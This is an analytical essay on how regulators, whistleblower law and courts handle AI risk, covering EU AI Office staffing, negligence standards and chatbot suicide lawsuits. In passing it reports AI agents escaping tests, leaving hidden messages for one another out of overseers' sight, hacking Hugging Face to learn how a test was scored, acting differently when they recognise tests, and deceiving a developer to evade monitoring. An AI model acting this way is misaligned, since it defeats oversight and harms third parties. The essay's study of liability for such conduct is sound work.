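Politicians' statements are a poor guide to what they know, because a politician can understand a risk and still have reasons to dismiss it. In 2024, eight members of Congress called the dangers that SB 1047 was meant to address hypothetical. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that President Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax", while the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, cites this summer's escaped agents as a reason for international rules.

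The laws themselves are better evidence of what lawmakers know. SB 53 describes a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, so its drafters must have known something about alignment research. The late amendment that made loss of control reportable only after an injury may have been a political compromise. If so, more technical training for legislators would not have prevented it.

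### How many specialists regulators have

The EU's AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Other counts from summer 2026 are slightly lower, at 36 in Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and 37 in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

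The office sent its safety questions to about ten companies that August, so the unit had roughly four people per company. METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating part of one incident.

Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* gives a lower estimate of the current staff, about 35 people, from the AI researcher Théophile Touzet, and says the work will probably take more than 150. A report by the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Nobody can know the right number before the office has completed a few investigations, but 150 and 160 are both about four times the current staff.

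The safety unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, while it was preparing to enforce the Act. Its new head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in telecoms and technology policy, but no direct experience of AI safety.

The European Commission hopes to recruit about 40 more people in 2027 for the AI Office's safety unit and its regulation and compliance unit. The two units now have 71 staff in total, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications from specialists in evaluations, alignment and loss of control, which suggests that the Commission knows the office lacks this expertise. The jobs depend on the 2027 budget, and the first contract lasts only a year.

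Britain has more specialists but no equivalent law for them to enforce. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies what advanced models can do, had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The institute can find a danger, but it cannot fine a developer or take a model off the market.

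There is no good measure of how much American state officials know about AI safety. Kevin Frazier, writing in AI Frontiers, doubts that state attorneys general have the specialised knowledge to oversee complex AI systems, but he gives no figures on their staff.

### Why they do not know more

Pay explains part of the shortage. Transformer found AI Office jobs advertised at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, when technical staff at the leading companies could easily earn more than a million. The office can hire only EU citizens, and it recruits so slowly that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two of its staff left for the British institute in 2025. The institute can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality, and it started with more than twice the AI Office's budget. Its growth suggests that a government can solve much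 of this problem by relaxing its own employment rules.

Probably the most important cause is that even a well-staffed regulator depends on what developers show it. The AI Act helps by letting the Commission fine a company for answering its requests with incorrect or misleading information, as Mondaq explains. An American court can also order a company to hand over its records, but usually only after a claim has survived an early attempt to dismiss it. The judge may then keep sensitive documents confidential, so other courts and the public never see them.

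Judges also learn from one another's decisions, but Baker and Hobart describe the case law on AI as limited. Musk v Altman added little, because the three-week trial ended in a ruling about dates. Other cases settle before a court can make findings. In 2025 a federal judge allowed Megan Garcia to sue Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court will use the case to decide how a careful company would have built or tested the chatbot.

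AI develops so quickly that official guidance goes out of date. Experts met in February 2021 to plan new chapters for the judges' manual, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Areas of Science, Engineering, and Medicine for the Courts* (2021). ChatGPT came out in 2022, and the manual appeared at the end of 2025, replacing an edition from 2011. Baker and Hobart expected the field to change before their guide was printed. This matters a great deal for what a judge believes an agent can do without supervision, and less for basic facts, such as that developers train models instead of writing them line by line.

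Disagreement among researchers is also an obstacle, and training for officials cannot remove it. If two good experts disagree about the chance of extinction, a judge is right to remain unsure. But researchers disagree much less about what has already happened, and a court needs no theory of superintelligence to establish that OpenAI's monitoring was switched off during a dangerous test.

### Employees who see a danger that is legal

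The people who know most about a developer's failures often work there. Whistleblower laws traditionally protect employees from punishment for reporting that somebody has broken the law. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies pointed out in an open letter that many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. An employee who reported one of those risks might have no protection.

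SB 53 partly closes this gap. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The employee can report the danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

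However, the new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Suppose one of the engineers who rebuilt OpenAI's internal service in early July had realised that agents were using it as a message board, and had told the attorney general. Safety was probably not part of the engineer's job, and even if it was, the engineer would have needed reason to fear a catastrophe on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job, but it requires a reasonable belief that something illegal has happened, and agents leaving notes for one another does not obviously break any law.

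Developers have some reason to want limits, since a report can reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. But telling the attorney general is much less risky than telling a newspaper. It would make sense to protect any employee or contractor who reports a serious failure of control to a public authority, without requiring them to estimate how many people it might kill.

In the EU, the Commission has launched a tool through which technology workers can report illegal conduct in confidence, according to AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The tool covers illegal conduct, as the traditional approach does, but the AI Act makes it illegal for a frontier developer to neglect systemic risks, so a report of serious danger will often be a report of illegality as well. An unreleased model that escapes during a test is again the uncertain case, because the Act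 may not apply to it.

### How long it took with medicines

American medicines law once had a similar gap between what was dangerous and what was illegal. The first federal statute, in 1906, dealt mainly with false labels and impure ingredients. In 1937 a company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing its safety. More than 100 people died. Selling an untested medicine was legal, so the government had to base its case on the product's name. The company had called it an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol, but it contained none.

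Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used that law to hold up thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. Kelsey had helped investigate the 1937 poisonings as a student. In 1962, Congress also required proof from well-controlled studies that drugs worked. That requirement came 56 years after the rules about labels, and both major reforms followed a disaster. Congress did not begin charging drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers until 1992.

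AI regulation has in some ways moved faster than drug regulation did, since the EU required frontier developers to assess loss of control before anyone had died from it. But when Congress required controlled trials for new drugs in 1962, doctors and statisticians had already spent years learning how to run them. Legislators cannot yet require an equally dependable test of whether a model will stay under control. Evaluators also face a difficulty that drug researchers did not, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

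## Is there a standard of reasonable care for AI developers?

Congress could wait to require drug trials until doctors knew how to run them, but a court hearing a negligence case has to rely on the science available. If an AI system injures someone and the victim sues, a jury may have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, even if nobody had a dependable way to test the model.

Jurors get little guidance on what reasonable care means. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The lawyers have to supply the detail, and much of their argument is about what a precaution would have cost and what other companies were doing. Judge Learned Hand wrote the best-known American ruling on each point.

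### What a precaution is worth

In January 1944 a barge carrying flour, the Anna C, broke away from a pier in New York harbour and sank. The owner's attendant had gone ashore, so nobody was on board to call for help in time. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) compared the burden of keeping someone on board (B) with the probability that the barge would break away (P) multiplied by the loss if it did (L). Under this test, an owner who omits a precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. Hand decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

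Lawyers call this the Hand formula. Few precautions remove a danger completely, so the useful figure for P is how much the precaution would have lowered the probability of harm. Jurors don't have to calculate anything, and some scholars prefer to explain negligence without economics, as Htin acknowledges in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. But the formula is a good way to see which facts a case depends on.

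In an invented example, a developer tests hacking agents without monitoring them. Monitoring would cost $5 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion intrusion from 2% to 0.5%. That reduction of 1.5 percentage points would prevent $15 million in expected harm, so leaving out the monitoring looks negligent. If monitoring would actually have cut the chance by only 0.3 points, to 1.7%, it would have prevented $3 million in expected harm, less than its cost, and the developer looks careful. The answer changes at a reduction of 0.5 points, where the expected harm prevented equals the cost of monitoring.

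An expert would struggle to say which side of that line the truth was on. Even if the developer could stage realistic trials of the whole test, telling a 2% intrusion rate from a 0.5% rate would take roughly 900 trials with monitoring and 900 without, by the usual statistical conventions. Telling 2% from 1.7% would take more than 30,000 of each, and the agents might behave differently if they recognised the trials as staged. The size of the loss is uncertain too. If the intrusion would have cost $300 million, even the full reduction of 1.5 points would reduce the expected loss by only $4.5 million, and the developer would again look careful.

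Htin also finds the burden hard to estimate, because nobody can debug a network of billions of numbers line by line. Without good figures, a court may reason backwards from the accident and assume the developer must have failed to take some precaution. That would be a mistake in the invented example, because even a developer that paid for the monitoring would have had a 1 in 200 chance of an intrusion. Htin hopes a central database of AI failures would supply better probabilities, and that insurers would make much the same calculation when they set premiums.

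The formula works much better when a precaution is cheap. In July 2026, OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not running it on the tests that led to the break-in. If extending the system to those tests would have cost $200,000, and the possible loss was again $1 billion, it needed to lower the risk by only 0.02 of a percentage point to justify the expense. A jury could be confident that it would have done so without a precise estimate. A jury would find it much harder to decide whether a careful developer would have delayed a release for six months, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, to reduce a risk that experts rate anywhere from negligible to severe.

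### When a whole industry is careless

A developer might answer that no other company monitored such tests either. Hand rejected that kind of defence in The T.J. Hooper (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Radio forecasts would have warned the crews, but the tugs had no working receivers. Hand held the owner liable even though most tug owners did not provide receivers. An industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt available precautions.

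*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force. If a court can find a common practice unreasonable, it can use a document such as NIST's risk framework to decide what companies should have done. The paper explains the tug ruling by the low price of a radio relative to the value of the cargo. But the radio was also easy to buy and plainly worked, which is not true of many AI safety measures. The rule therefore creates a real risk of liability for a developer that leaves a dangerous test connected to the internet, but less risk for one that has not adopted an experimental method for reading a model's intentions.

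### Where a jury could look for the standard

Rivals' practice is probably the most persuasive evidence that a precaution was possible, because it shows that another company could take it at a bearable cost. Several developers now monitor conversations for signs that a user is in distress, so one that didn't would need to explain why. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model because of its hacking abilities, which makes it harder for other developers to argue that delay is commercially unrealistic. But there are few frontier developers and much of what they do is secret, so "industry custom" may mean the practices of four or five companies, which a claimant cannot easily find out about.

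Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer pay extra damages after a catastrophe if it lacked a concrete precaution that at least one comparable company used, and that precaution would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. This would give companies a reason to publicise their precautions, since doing so would put pressure on competitors to match them.

Official guidance carries more authority but gives less detail. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, complains that NIST leaves metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" in its framework and admits that experts do not agree on how to measure the risks. Htin would still give the framework a large role. If an AI system caused a harm that nobody could explain, Htin would have courts presume that the developer was negligent unless it could document that it had followed NIST's framework or another widely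 recognised one. Texas law already protects developers who comply with such frameworks.

Htin's proposal would make trials simpler and help claimants who sue a developer with no records. It would also reward developers for paperwork, whether or not their models were safe.

Published research is better at showing that a danger exists than what to do about it. Ramakrishnan cites a 2024 experiment in which language models deceived people in a simulated company without being told to, and concludes that fraud by an AI agent is readily foreseeable. The experiment does not show which safeguard would stop such fraud. Choi thinks a reasonable developer would know the techniques in common use but would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that few people had put into practice.

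Earlier incidents, especially the developer's own, are the best evidence of all because they show that the danger is real and usually which safeguard failed. Htin argues that once a failure has appeared often enough in a shared database, ignorance of it should be no defence. Developers can also update a hosted model remotely, which costs far less than recalling cars, so they have less excuse for a slow repair. In a negligence case about the July break-in, what OpenAI's staff had noticed in May would probably matter more than any government framework.

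### Do strong promises raise a company's exposure?

A claimant's lawyer will naturally look to the developer's own safety framework for a standard of care. The framework is not automatically the legal standard, because a company can promise more or less than reasonable care requires. American courts often let jurors hear about a company's internal rules without telling them that breaking a rule is in itself negligence. Jurors will still find a broken promise much easier to understand than a dispute over 0.3 of a percentage point.

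Ramakrishnan would go further and use developers' voluntary commitments to help establish that a duty exists. Many developers promised the US and other governments that they would guard against models that commit crimes or similar wrongs. Under the principle of estoppel, courts sometimes stop people from going back on a representation that someone else relied on. Ramakrishnan concedes that a person defrauded by an AI agent has probably never read the commitments. But governments obtained them partly to protect such people, and may have regulated less because of them. This is a reasonable argument for changing the law, though a claimant would be unwise to depend on it today.

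Strong safety commitments can increase a company's legal exposure, but mainly when it breaks them. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for deception and another promises nothing. If a reasonable company would have run the tests, the second developer is negligent for skipping them, even though it made no promise. If the tests go beyond reasonable care, a developer that breaks its promise to run them is worse off than one that never promised, and its lawyers may advise vaguer wording next time.

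Courts could reduce that problem by treating a commitment as evidence that a precaution was feasible, without assuming that the law required everything in it. A company that keeps a demanding promise also has evidence to show a jury. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence law, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that following or exceeding best practices offers some protection from ruin.

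California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Choi explains that breaking some safety laws, such as traffic laws, counts as proof of unreasonable conduct, a rule called negligence per se. A claimant could try to extend this rule to SB 53 and argue that a company that ignored its framework was automatically careless. The company would reply that the legislature let it decide what the framework contains and gave enforcement to the state, so the outcome is hard to predict.

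### Reasonable care or customary care

Choi wants courts to focus on the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. Laws based on computing power, and theories that treat AI as a defective object or a wild animal, let engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. Negligence law would have courts examine the engineers' decisions. A hobbyist who builds a model would have to know what any reasonably prudent developer knows, just as a newly licensed driver must meet the same standard as other drivers. The standard could still vary with the job, so a court might expect more knowledge from someone who designs a model than from someone who cleans its training data.

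Experts may not agree on good practice. Software engineers have argued for decades about how to write reliable programs, and they still disagree. In medicine and law, American courts often handle such disagreement by applying a test of customary care instead of reasonable care. Under this test, a doctor is negligent only for departing from the profession's accepted practice, and following a respectable minority school of thought is enough to avoid negligence. Jurors cannot decide that the whole profession should have done better.

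In the Lawfare essay, Choi considers customary care arguably the better fit for AI, because methods are changing quickly and a single standard might be premature. Experts would still have to explain the custom in court, and practices so bad that nobody defends them would still breach the standard. In a longer article, *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) proposes strict liability for the immediate future, while AI is new and society can do without it. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, Choi argues, courts should move to customary care for matters of professional judgement and to ordinary reasonable care wherever experts can agree on a baseline.

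The article gives three conditions for treating an occupation as a profession: the work depends on subjective judgement, carries a high risk of bad outcomes, and serves a vital social function. AI development easily meets the risk condition. Choi doubted in 2024 that it served a vital social function, but that doubt has weakened as people and businesses rely more on AI. On subjective judgement, Choi expects AI developers to agree with one another more than ordinary programmers do, because they use similar methods and learn by trial and error which ones work.

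That agreement is mostly about how to make a model capable. Developers agree much less about how to keep one under control, yet a customary-care test would govern those decisions, which matter most for AI safety. Under that test the tug owner would probably have won, because going without a radio was the custom. A profession with thousands of independent members has some protection against a bad custom because somebody is likely to object, but a handful of companies racing one another have less. Ordinary reasonable care seems the better rule for frontier developers, even though jurors will sometimes apply it badly.

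Other scholars would have courts judge the AI system itself. Under one version, a developer would be responsible if its system made more mistakes than a competent person would, much as an employer is responsible for a careless clerk. Ramakrishnan shows how this can go wrong. If nearly every doctor uses the same diagnostic model, comparing its error rate with theirs means comparing the model with itself. And if a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible because it relied on a bad database that its developer attached, the developer may have been careless even if the chatbot's answer was reasonable given that database.

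*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a compromise in which courts would examine a system's safety architecture, the safeguards built into it, as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. This helps when a company's records are poor. But inspecting the model alone would have missed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring in July.

### A duty that covers fraud and intrusion

Even a developer that was plainly careless may owe nothing, because negligence law mainly protects people against physical injury and property damage. Ramakrishnan calls these gaps "remedial black holes" and describes an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer failed to test it. The customer has lost only money, and American law imposes no duty to take care against purely financial loss outside certain special relationships. The same problem arises if a chatbot talks to a child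 in a sexual way and causes severe distress but no physical harm.

One of the examples resembles the Hugging Face break-in. An agent repeatedly enters a company's online database without deleting anything, but the company has to spend a lot of money investigating and protecting itself. According to Ramakrishnan, tort law currently offers no remedy for this. If that is right, Hugging Face could lose a negligence claim even if it proved that monitoring was cheap, that OpenAI had warning from its own agents' behaviour in May, and that any careful company would have switched the monitoring on.

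Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. For the database, a court could borrow from the federal computer hacking statute. The duty would help in a case like July's only if it also covered agents that escape during a test.

A duty to avoid causing any severe distress would be simpler, but too broad. People who had grown attached to a chatbot could sue when the company retired it, and some users did grieve when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025. Limiting the duty to behaviour that would be seriously wrong in a human avoids such claims.

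In 2023, New York's highest court let a claim proceed against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that fraud was a risk. Ramakrishnan argues that the case against an AI developer is stronger, because the developer made the agent and the bank had only hired the employee. The comparison works well for a company whose agents have already misbehaved, but less well for one with no such history. A judge might also prefer to leave the decision to extend liability this far to the legislature.

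### Letting a jury infer carelessness

Ramakrishnan also proposes making it easier for some claimants to prove carelessness. A claimant normally has to show what the developer did wrong, often with expert evidence. The few experts on frontier models may still own shares in the leading companies that once employed them, or need those companies' permission to study the models. Under the proposal, some claimants could reach a jury by showing only that the model had malfunctioned, for instance that it had encouraged a user to commit suicide or confirmed a psychotic user's belief that a relative was plotting murder. The jury could then infer carelessness but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

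This builds on an old rule called res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless, because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless.

Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests several tests: behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort in a human, behaviour that breaks a clear expectation of safety, or behaviour that goes against the developer's own specific intentions. Under the last test, a company's published rules for its model could become evidence against it. A company could not avoid the test by publishing nothing, because it would also cover intentions that a careful developer ought to have had.

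How strongly a malfunction suggests that a developer was careless depends on how often careful developers' models malfunction too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers are careless and that 10% of their models eventually do something terrible. If only 1% of careful developers' models do the same, a terrible act raises the chance that its developer was careless from 50% to about 91%. If 8% of careful developers' models do, the chance rises only to about 56%, so the malfunction gives the jury very little evidence of carelessness.

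Ramakrishnan thinks a serious malfunction usually means that the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew of the danger and released the model anyway. That seems right for a chatbot that encourages suicide, which developers know how to test for. It is less convincing for a model that passed good tests because it recognised them as tests. Ramakrishnan could reply that releasing a model is itself careless if the developer cannot rule out terrible harm. But then the jury would have to weigh the whole decision to release, and could no longer infer carelessness from the malfunction alone.

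The weaker version of the rule still looks worth adopting for familiar failures. It would save injured people money and strengthen their position in settlement talks, and a developer could still win by showing it had been careful. Reversing the burden of proof would be harder to justify for new kinds of failure, because a careful developer may be no better able than the claimant to explain what happened.

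### What a developer should have foreseen

A developer has to guard only against harm it could reasonably foresee, and many people expect AI companies to escape liability on this ground. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) notes that companies often claim they cannot know how a system reached a harmful decision. Mukherjee and Chang worry that a system's autonomy makes it hard to tell what its makers could have foreseen.

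A developer may be able to foresee that a model could cause harm even if it cannot explain why the model acted as it did. Similarly, the owner of a dog that bites can foresee that it might bite a visitor without knowing why it bit a particular one. Choi explains that the precise manner of an injury does not matter if the developer should have foreseen its general nature, and is not persuaded when a developer blames the model's independent choices. California passed a law in 2025 that bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, though they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

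Developers do not seem to be relying on unpredictability in court so far. Ramakrishnan looked for a case in which a developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Developers instead argue that they took reasonable precautions. They have good reason to avoid claiming unpredictability, since a jury might wonder why a company released something it could neither predict nor control. Fathom reports that in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, the court let the negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the developers knew of the risks when they released the chatbot.

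Safety researchers have warned for years that models may evade their developers' controls. Whether such a general warning makes a particular act foreseeable depends on what else the developer knew. OpenAI was testing agents' ability to hack, without the usual safeguards, a few weeks after other agents had reached the internet. In that setting, an attack on somebody else's computers was the most obvious risk. OpenAI did not need to foresee that the agents would attack Hugging Face in particular, or that they would do so to learn how the test was scored.

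The Anthropic model that filed real visa applications instead of practice ones is a harder case. Nothing suggests that it was trying to evade anyone's control, so a warning about evasion would not have helped much in predicting what it did. A more ordinary warning, that agents with internet access sometimes act on real websites by mistake, would have been much more useful.

If courts considered a danger foreseeable whenever researchers had described it, the foreseeability requirement would exclude almost nothing, because researchers have described nearly every danger up to human extinction. A developer that published a long and honest list of risks might also be worse off than one that published none. Courts would do better to ask which precautions the warning would have justified. A general warning about loss of control is enough to require a company to take general precautions, such as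 isolating the agents, monitoring them and having a way to stop them, but not to prepare for every way they might escape.

When no available precaution could have prevented a model's behaviour, the careless act may be releasing the model at all, as Ramakrishnan argues against Weil. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, one judge said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. The woman lost because balls seldom left the ground and the risk was small. A jury could apply the same reasoning to a frontier model, but it would need to know whether the remaining risk was substantial, and for the newest dangers even experts may not know.

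### Human oversight that cannot keep up

Many developers and their customers will say that a person was supervising the system, and the law encourages this answer. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Htin describes a Californian proposal to require human approval before AI acts in critical infrastructure.

There is good evidence that people are bad at supervising automated systems. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which people in a simulated fire followed a guidance robot that had malfunctioned earlier instead of taking a clearly marked exit. People also stop paying attention when a machine is nearly always right. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin borrows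 the term "liability sponge" for someone in the driver's position, who absorbs the blame for a system they could not realistically supervise.

Under the Hand formula, a developer fairly clearly cannot claim much credit for hiring a supervisor who cannot catch the errors, because such a supervisor does not lower the probability of harm. Someone who must approve 600 of an agent's actions in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. That may be enough to check a refund but not a change to a bank's security software. In July, OpenAI's staff didn't know about the agents' message board, so asking them to read more messages would have been no substitute for automatic monitoring.

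Htin argues that when AI detects tumours that no doctor can see, the burden of checking its work becomes practically infinite, and the calculation breaks down. That overstates the problem. Instead of checking each scan by eye, the hospital can test the tool on old scans where doctors already know the outcome, and keep measuring its error rate after it goes into use.

Htin's practical suggestions are more useful. A hospital or company that relies on human oversight should train supervisors on examples of the system failing, and the system should indicate when it is unsure. The system should also slow people down at important moments. It could, for example, require a judge to record a view before seeing a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending. These measures cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, so a jury could reasonably expect them now. Where nobody can supervise an agent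 at the speed it works, reasonable care may mean limiting what the agent can do.

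## Can an injured person prove a defect and its cause?

Under product liability law, a person hurt by a chatbot does not have to prove carelessness, but must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Both are hard to show for a trained model, and an American claimant must also show that a chatbot is a product. By early December 2026, families and governments had brought dozens of these claims, but none appears to have reached a jury verdict.

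### Two teenagers

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. According to Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a therapist who did not know about the app had blamed social media for Sewell's problems, and his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character whether she wanted him to come home to her. The chatbot answered yes, and he killed himself moments later.

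Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech, or alternatively that the app was a service, not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including product liability, though Futurism reports that she dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. The court dismissed the lawsuit after the parties agreed to settle, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

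In Raine v OpenAI, the parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 aged 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and helped him plan it. He had started using it for schoolwork seven months earlier. According to Orlins's summary in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT brought up suicide six times as often as Adam did and advised him against leaving a sign that his family might notice. OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but the conversations continued.

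OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company answered that he broke terms of service forbidding users to seek advice on self-harm, that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, and that he had told the chatbot that people he turned to for help ignored him.

A California court has grouped Raine with eleven other cases before one judge in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the first eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Grouping the cases saves the parties from arguing the same points twelve times, but it does not settle who is right.

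### Product or service

A boiler is a product, but fitting it is a service, and a family that sues over the fitting has to prove carelessness. A chatbot resembles a product because millions of people use the same system, and a service because it produces a new answer for each of them.

Conway held that the Character.AI app was a product as long as the defect came from its design and not from "ideas or expressions" within it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. Lawyers disagree about how much that settled. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) says the ruling confirms that courts are extending product law to AI systems. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which takes the defence side, says the question remained open. The second reading is fair, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the claimant's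 allegations are true. One trial judge's ruling also does not bind other trial judges.

In the San Francisco cases, OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). It went further in Florida, where victims and relatives have sued over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University by a gunman who had used ChatGPT. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT cannot be a product, "much less a defective one". The claimants amended their complaints, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended versions too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

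A Chinese court has already treated a chatbot as a service. In June 2025, Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it gave him false information about the main campus. When he objected, it generated replies affirming the information, offering him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggesting that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed.

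The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as the company's agent. It also refused to apply strict liability. Soha's *AI thông tin sai và trách nhiệm bồi thường*, a Vietnamese account of the ruling, gives three reasons: generative AI has no fixed, testable quality standard, its provider cannot fully predict or control the output, and strict liability would hold back innovation. The judges understood how these models work, and treated their unpredictability as a reason not to hold the company strictly liable. A claimant could equally argue that this unpredictability is the kind of danger strict liability exists to cover.

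Liang would probably have lost under strict liability too. HK01's *中國首例｜AI稱提供錯誤信息可賠10萬* reports that he produced no evidence of actual loss. The ruling may still help people with more serious injuries. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* explains that a provider only has to take reasonable steps to make answers accurate and to warn users clearly of the system's limits, but that courts will generally presume fault if the system generates clearly illegal or harmful content. Encouraging a child to commit suicide seems likely to count as such content, so Chinese parents might not have to prove carelessness even though the chatbot is a service.

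### Is it speech?

American companies can raise a free-speech defence, which the Hangzhou court did not need to consider. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to receive speech as well as the right to speak, and Character.AI relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the output was speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades.

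An appeals court could end most of these cases by ruling instead that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that most claims, including those for negligence, would then fail unless the claimant could show that the words met the Supreme Court's demanding test for inciting violence. Messages that reinforced a user's despair over several months would be unlikely to meet that test.

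Companies may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people post. This defence looks weaker for a chatbot because it composes its own answers.

The closest thing to a verdict on AI harm comes from a social media case, in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user and awarded millions of dollars. On 9 June 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the claimant regardless of the app's content, and held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the claim. Meta expects to win on appeal.

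Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than in a social media feed. A feed can be endless whatever posts it contains, but a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user appears only in the words it produces. Claimants have a stronger case when they complain about a missing age check, or a warning system that flagged 377 messages but did not interrupt the conversation. A court could decide that chatbot output is speech and still let those claims go to a jury.

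### Two tests for a defective design

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a boiler with a cracked valve. It has a design defect if the design itself was unsafe, so that every boiler of that model is dangerous. Inadequate warnings can make a product defective too. Most chatbot claims are about design and warnings.

American courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in another way the maker could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Many states also require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, a practical change that would have reduced the danger.

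A 1978 California decision about a construction loader allows a claimant to use either test. The state's highest court later limited the consumer-expectations test to products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience. If the claimant chooses risk-utility and shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. This considerably helps someone suing over a model that even its developer cannot fully explain.

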